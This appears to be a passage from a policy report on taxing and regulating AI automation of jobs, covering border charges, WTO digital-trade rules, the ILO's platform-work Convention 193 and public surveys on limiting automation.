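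Under the €5 charge, none of these claims would count as automated, because a person approved each one. Foreign suppliers could avoid the charge the same way, and some would be tempted to have staff approve claims without reading them. If the coalition instead defined automation by its effect on employment, it could not classify a program until an employer had used it, and the classification could differ between employers.

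### The effect on poorer exporters

A charge on imported AI services could hurt outsourcing companies in India and the Philippines that adopt AI to keep their foreign clients. Their governments may struggle to fund protection that a rich coalition would accept as equivalent. Jose reports similar concerns that duties on digital trade could raise costs for small exporters and reduce their access to foreign markets.

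But the charge could also help these countries, because it would not apply to people. In the earlier example, software costs the insurer €10,000 a year for each job it replaces, and a handler in Manila costs €12,000. The charge adds €22,000 to the cost of the software, so the insurer would hire people in Manila. The charge would then preserve work for people without bringing any of it back to the coalition, where a handler costs €50,000. A coalition that wanted to protect its own workers would be tempted to charge for the human service as well, but then it could no longer claim to be regulating AI.

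Developing countries also disagree among themselves. Some want the right to charge duties on digital imports, for revenue and to give local technology firms time to grow. Jose cites economic models in which the revenue would probably be small and the harm from higher prices would outweigh it, though other studies use different assumptions.

### What a carbon border charge can measure

The EU's carbon border charge is the obvious model for a charge on automation. Since January 2026, it has applied to imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. If a manufacturer emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel, and EU producers pay €75 per tonne of emissions, the importer will owe €150 once the scheme has fully phased in. If the manufacturer has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions in its own country, the importer deducts €40. Russia challenged the charge's legality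 at the WTO in 2025.

An authority can measure emissions at the factory or estimate them from the fuel and production process, but labour has no unit that works as well.

| Possible unit | How to check it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled without a person | Software logs and staff records | People can approve claims without reading them |
| Hours of human work per claim | Payroll and claim numbers | Penalises any gain in efficiency |
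| Jobs replaced | Payroll before and after | Misses companies that never hired anyone |

The number of claims processed is the most practical basis for a charge, because suppliers already count claims to bill for them, but it doesn't measure harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a factory emits it, so the EU can argue that its carbon border charge protects the climate and not only its own steelmakers. When software replaces a claims handler in Manila, however, most of the harm falls on the handler and the local economy. If the coalition's concern is that cheap foreign AI costs its own workers their jobs, the charge shields domestic producers from competition, and trade law exists to limit that kind of protection.

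The comparison is closer if the charge is meant to stop firms from avoiding a domestic automation tax. Both charges then prevent leakage from a domestic rule, and the unit charged is the one the coalition already taxes at home. A government without its own automation tax could not make this argument.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Chen lists the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, then still in force, among the obstacles to protecting workers. WTO members adopted it in 1998 and renewed it repeatedly, apart from two temporary lapses, but it expired in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), USTR blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. Jose adds that those two countries had favoured a two-year extension. In October 2026 the WTO's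 General Council again failed to reach a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The coalition gains less from this than it might seem. The moratorium was a political commitment that nobody could enforce through a WTO dispute, and practical problems probably did more than the moratorium to prevent duties. Indonesia created a tariff category for downloaded software and other digital goods but set the rate at zero. To charge a duty on a settled claim, customs officers would have to decide when it entered the country, what it was worth and where it came from. Its origin is not obvious if an American company trained the model, a server in Ireland runs it and a firm in the neighbouring country sells the service.

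Many governments have made the same promise elsewhere. Sixty-seven WTO members have concluded an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties among its parties, and 23 members made a separate pledge that took effect on 8 May 2026. The United States has obtained permanent bans in several bilateral deals, often by threatening tariffs on other products. Jose warns that some of these promises lack the exceptions found in ordinary trade agreements.

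India and other countries have blocked the addition of the 67-member agreement to WTO law, and the United States insists that it is not a WTO agreement, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports. Its participants are going ahead under interim arrangements. The agreement does not prevent them from charging internal taxes that comply with WTO rules, which is another reason for the coalition to tax all automated claims alike instead of charging a customs duty.

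### Source code and proof of human work

To collect the charge, the coalition would need evidence of whether people settled the claims that a supplier reports as human work. Some digital trade agreements bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of its sale. The CPTPP, an agreement among 11 Pacific countries that took effect in 2018, has such a clause for mass-market software. The USMCA clause also covers algorithms, but it lets regulators and courts require access for a specific investigation or case.

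No WTO-wide rule of this kind exists. The United States withdrew its support for one in the e-commerce negotiations in October 2023, and the 67-member agreement leaves out source code. The existing clauses could prevent a coalition from demanding the code of every foreign claims program in advance. They would interfere less with the charge, because staff records and the time spent on each claim are better evidence of human work than the code. If the coalition wanted to know whether software had discriminated against workers, it might need the code or extensive tests of the program, and the exceptions for investigations would matter more.

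### Disputes without an appeal body

The WTO's Appellate Body still has no judges. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the judges had created obligations members never agreed to. At the same meeting, it objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on the forced-labour tariff and another duty. A country can delay a panel this way only once, so Brazil can obtain one by asking again.

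If the neighbour won its case against the €5 charge, the coalition could stall the ruling by appealing, but the appeal would not protect the coalition from retaliation. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against countries that block its cases this way, and others could do the same.

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom take part, but the United States and India do not. A Chinese complaint about a European charge on AI services could therefore end in a binding decision, while the same complaint from the United States or India could remain unresolved indefinitely.

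## Votes, negotiating positions and surveys

Trade law limits how far a coalition can penalise outsiders, so a common rule depends largely on how many governments join willingly. The best recent evidence of their willingness is Convention 193, the ILO's treaty on platform work. It passed by a huge majority, but only after workers had given up several demands. Governments that vote for a treaty also do not have to ratify it.

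### Who voted for Convention 193

At the annual conference, each ILO member state's government has two votes, and its employers and workers have one each. A convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. On 12 June 2026, 406 delegates voted for Convention 193, 8 voted against and 36 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). De Stefano also gives 36 abstentions. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, gives 38 and describes the eight votes against as countries, but individual delegates cast them.

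Only two governments, the United States and New Zealand, voted against. If each used both its votes, the other four votes against came from employers or workers. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and similar businesses, names 11 governments that abstained. With two votes each, they would account for 22 of the 36 abstentions, leaving 14 for employers and workers. According to an article in the online magazine Bot Populi, 14 governments abstained, which would leave eight.

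The accounts also differ on which governments abstained. RIPESS lists Germany as abstaining, but Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, lists it as a supporter. The Bot Populi article lists Australia and Japan as abstaining, but Human Rights Watch lists Australia as a supporter, and Le Poidevin lists Japan as one. They agree that Britain abstained, and nobody disputes that India did.

The total of 406 is a poor measure of government support, because half of the votes belong to employers and workers, who cannot ratify conventions. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws* reports that India's employer and worker delegates both voted for the convention while its government abstained.

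A vote also records only the view of the government in office at the time. A Brazilian official told Brasil de Fato (2025) that Chile was one of Brazil's main allies in the campaign for a binding treaty. A conservative government took office in Chile in March 2026, and Chile abstained three months later.

### How employers came to support a treaty

Employers at first opposed any binding treaty. Vogt, a lawyer at the Solidarity Center, an American labour rights group, recalls that an ILO expert meeting in 2022 ended without conclusions after strong opposition from employers and a late-night walkout. In May 2025 the German employers' confederation, BDA (2025), argued for a non-binding recommendation because platform work was complex, fast-changing and very local. According to the Brazilian official, employers in the United States, China and Japan also wanted a recommendation.

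They lost that argument in June 2025, when the negotiating committee chose a binding convention by 1,480 votes to 1,064, according to CICOPA's *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025). The totals exceed the roughly 450 representatives who took part because ILO committees weight votes to give governments, employers and workers equal power. If all the workers voted for a convention and all the employers against, at least about three-quarters of the government votes were in favour.

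Employers then concentrated on the content. A negotiator for public-sector unions writes in Bot Populi that the employers' spokesperson routinely tried to add the phrase "according to national law and practice", which would let governments carry on as before. Workers wanted duties that applied directly to platforms, and rights for unions as well as individuals. In 2025 they also proposed access to the source code of the software that manages workers. According to the negotiator, this proposal angered American employers so much that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it.

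Negotiators settled only about 15% of the text in 2025, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app-based drivers and riders. In *ILC114* (2026), its closing statement to the conference, the European Union complained that employers and workers had made a private deal and presented it to governments as a "fait accompli", even though governments would have to implement it.

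### What workers gave up

The table compares some of the workers' demands and earlier drafts with the final text, mostly using Tripathy's account.

| Subject | Earlier draft or workers' demand | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an employee | Decide "primarily" by the facts | Decide "mainly" by the facts, "among other elements" |
| Pay of self-employed workers | Extend the pay rules to them | Governments must consider doing so |
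| Automated systems | Platforms must not infringe basic rights | Governments must ensure responsible use |
| Harmful automated decisions | Review by a human | Review with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Governing law | Law of the country where the work is done | "Preferably" that law |
| Company secrets | Access to source code | Governments must protect sensitive business information |

Some of these changes may make little difference in court. Vogt notes that the equally authoritative French and Spanish versions still use a word meaning "primarily" in the first case. The EU told delegates that the convention establishes a principle of human review. De Stefano gives some weight to governments' reactions in committee when they first saw the privately negotiated articles, so the EU's statement could help workers who argue for a strict reading.

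The change to the governing law matters more, because it makes forum shopping easier, and Tripathy counts it as a loss. He goes through the convention article by article and finds eight wins for workers, nine losses and four mixed results. Some of the losses he counts are clauses that workers had hoped to improve but that stayed the same, such as the one on social security.

Workers also lost protections that negotiators had moved out of the treaty. Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention* (May 2026) warned that the latest draft had moved several protections to an accompanying, non-binding recommendation. The conference then ran out of time to adopt the recommendation, so for now those protections have no force even as guidance. Tripathy expects negotiators to return to the recommendation within two or three years.

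The United States Council for International Business, whose negotiator led for employers worldwide, supported the result. USCIB (2026) welcomed that negotiators had "firmly rejected" a presumption, like the one in EU law, that platform workers are employees. Counterview's *'Warning, not a victory'* (2026) reports that an Indian union of platform workers rejected the convention as a "compromised text" that leaves too much power with platforms. Monica Tepfer, who negotiated for the international union confederation, called the convention "unquestionably a victory" in Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Right to a Human Decision* (2026) and argued that compromise is not weakness.

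Tepfer has a point, since employers who had wanted no treaty accepted the first binding global rules on algorithmic management. But the text that passed almost unanimously left employment status to national law and did not restrict the replacement of workers, so the vote is weak evidence of how governments would vote on stricter rules.

### What divides governments

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, told the conference that the United States did not support a prescriptive, binding convention for fast-changing parts of the economy. Le Poidevin quotes him saying that overly rigid rules "hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help". This fits the government's wider position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and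 global governance of AI".

However, the United States does not oppose all international labour rules. It uses the USMCA to enforce union rights in Mexican factories, and it charges tariffs over forced labour. These measures mostly pressure employers abroad, while Convention 193 would have regulated platforms in the United States too. Business lobbying does not fully explain the American vote either, because the main US business group in the talks supported the treaty. The group may have risked little by doing so, since the United States seldom ratifies ILO conventions, but its members also operate in countries that might ratify the treaty.

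The EU had less to lose from the convention because it already has stricter rules on platform work. If other countries adopted even part of those rules, European workers would be at less of a disadvantage when platforms decide where to send online tasks. In its closing statement, the EU praised the convention's rules on automated systems but also the flexibility they left to governments.

On AI in general, the EU worries more about investment. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The EU later postponed the AI Act's main duties for employers, which also suggests that it would hesitate to act alone in taxing or restricting automation.

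China voted for the convention, according to Le Poidevin. Its government also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Under the plan, officials are also to assess employment risks and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. The rulings in favour of Zhou and Liu, the two workers whose jobs AI took over, fit this approach. China can pursue both aims through national law without a treaty.

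Lower-income countries were divided on the convention. Indonesia and Namibia supported it, while Bangladesh and India abstained. India had argued that countries needed room to write rules suited to their own labour markets and that early international commitments could constrain a changing industry. India has about 12 million gig workers and too few regular jobs, so it has reason to worry about discouraging platforms. But four Indian states already require platforms to disclose some information about their automated systems, so the abstention shows reluctance to accept an international commitment rather than opposition to all rules.

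Many of these countries have long suspected that rich ones use labour standards to keep out their goods. In 1996, trade ministers named the ILO as the competent body for labour standards and declared that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage developing countries. Convention 193 hardly threatens that advantage, because it restricts no imports and sets no international wage. A coalition's charge on AI services from countries with weaker protection would threaten that advantage much more directly, so Indonesia's vote for the convention does not suggest that it would accept such a charge.

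### Regulation as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. In the national version, the players move in turn:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies comply or try to evade the rule.
3. If they evade it, the government either tolerates this or tightens enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad.
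4. Companies that face tighter enforcement can still leave the market.

Depending on these choices, a country either has no regulation or has rules that companies obey, partly evade or leave the market to avoid. A manager's check on every dismissal would cost the insurer in the earlier examples €20,000 a year, so it would probably comply. A ban on replacing its 1,000 claims handlers would cost it €40 million a year in lost savings, so it would have a strong reason to look for a way around the rule, and the government would need to be willing to pursue it abroad. The insurer would leave the market only if its profits there were smaller than the cost of complying.

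In the international version, governments also compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: separate national rules with some evasion, harmonisation, one powerful government setting the standard for everyone, or markets so divided that companies need a different product for each. They consider worldwide harmonisation unlikely in the short to medium term and instead expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules where it matters most to them and cooperate where they clearly gain. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that countries with similar interests may harmonise their rules in clubs.

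Companies can also influence rules by persuading a regulator to adopt their view, which Lancieri and colleagues call regulatory capture. Lancieri and colleagues warn that countries could end up with common rules that mainly serve companies. Convention 193 is a mixed case, because employers kept out a presumption of employment but accepted duties to explain automated decisions.

The account is a framework for thinking about strategy and does not estimate how likely each result is. Some of its evidence is out of date. Lancieri and colleagues cite a bill in Congress that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July 2025.

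The framework also fits AI developers better than employers. Developers may want common rules because building a different model for each market is expensive. Multinational employers already follow different dismissal laws in each country, so one more difference adds little expense. Companies therefore have less reason to lobby for common labour rules than for common product rules, and governments that want common labour rules will get less help from business.

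### From adoption to ratification

Two earlier ILO conventions also passed by large majorities, but most of the organisation's 187 members have not ratified them. The 2011 convention on domestic workers passed by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions, and about 40 countries had ratified it by 2025. The 2019 convention on violence and harassment passed by 439 to 7, with 30 abstentions, and about 50 countries had ratified it by 2025. The American government voted for the domestic workers' convention but never ratified it.

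In August 2026, after the vote, Germany's labour ministry sent Convention 193 to parliament for information, as Deutscher Bundestag's *Mitteilung über eine angenommene Urkunde eines Übereinkommens der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (2026) records. The ministry had taken an active part in the negotiations, but it promised only to examine whether Germany could ratify the convention and, if so, to propose a law. The EU likewise told the conference that its members would first analyse what they would have to change.

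Ratification does not guarantee enforcement either. Le Poidevin notes that complaints to the ILO can lead to investigations and put pressure on governments. Workers may also be able to sue a platform under national law, but they may lack the expertise to use their rights. The public-sector union negotiator reports that Spain's law on algorithmic transparency has rarely been used because the software is too complex for unions or labour inspectors to handle.

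### Public support for national and international limits

In May 2017, long before generative AI, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,135 US adults about limits on replacing workers with machines. When they had to choose, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace, even if the machines were better and cheaper, while 41% thought businesses were justified in replacing people with machines that did better work at lower cost. In the same survey, 85% favoured restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. Support for this policy was 27 percentage points higher than for limits on job numbers, though it would be much stricter than most such limits, which shows how much the wording matters. The question about dangerous jobs put more emphasis on protecting people and did not mention better or cheaper work.

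Opposition to some kinds of algorithmic management is stronger. In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 US adults whether employers should use AI to make final hiring decisions, and 71% opposed it while 7% favoured it. This suggests that voters might accept a requirement for human decisions more readily than limits on automation, though the two surveys were five years apart and asked different kinds of questions.

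In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts working in the United States. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. That question was about AI in general, so an expert who wanted safety tests could agree without wanting any limit on layoffs.

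Surveys of employers show mainly how many firms a rule would affect. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites a 2025 OECD survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. In that survey, 90% of American managers worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79% in the European countries. A rule for all employers would therefore reach far more firms than Convention 193 does, and many of them would have a reason to oppose it. But these figures don't measure what managers think of regulating the tools.

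The broadest evidence on public support for international rules comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. About 76% wanted international laws on AI, and 69% wanted regulation by their own government. People could support both, so the result does not show that they prefer a treaty to a national law. The question also did not cover jobs, or whether people would still support international rules that raised prices or prevented their own parliament from changing the law.
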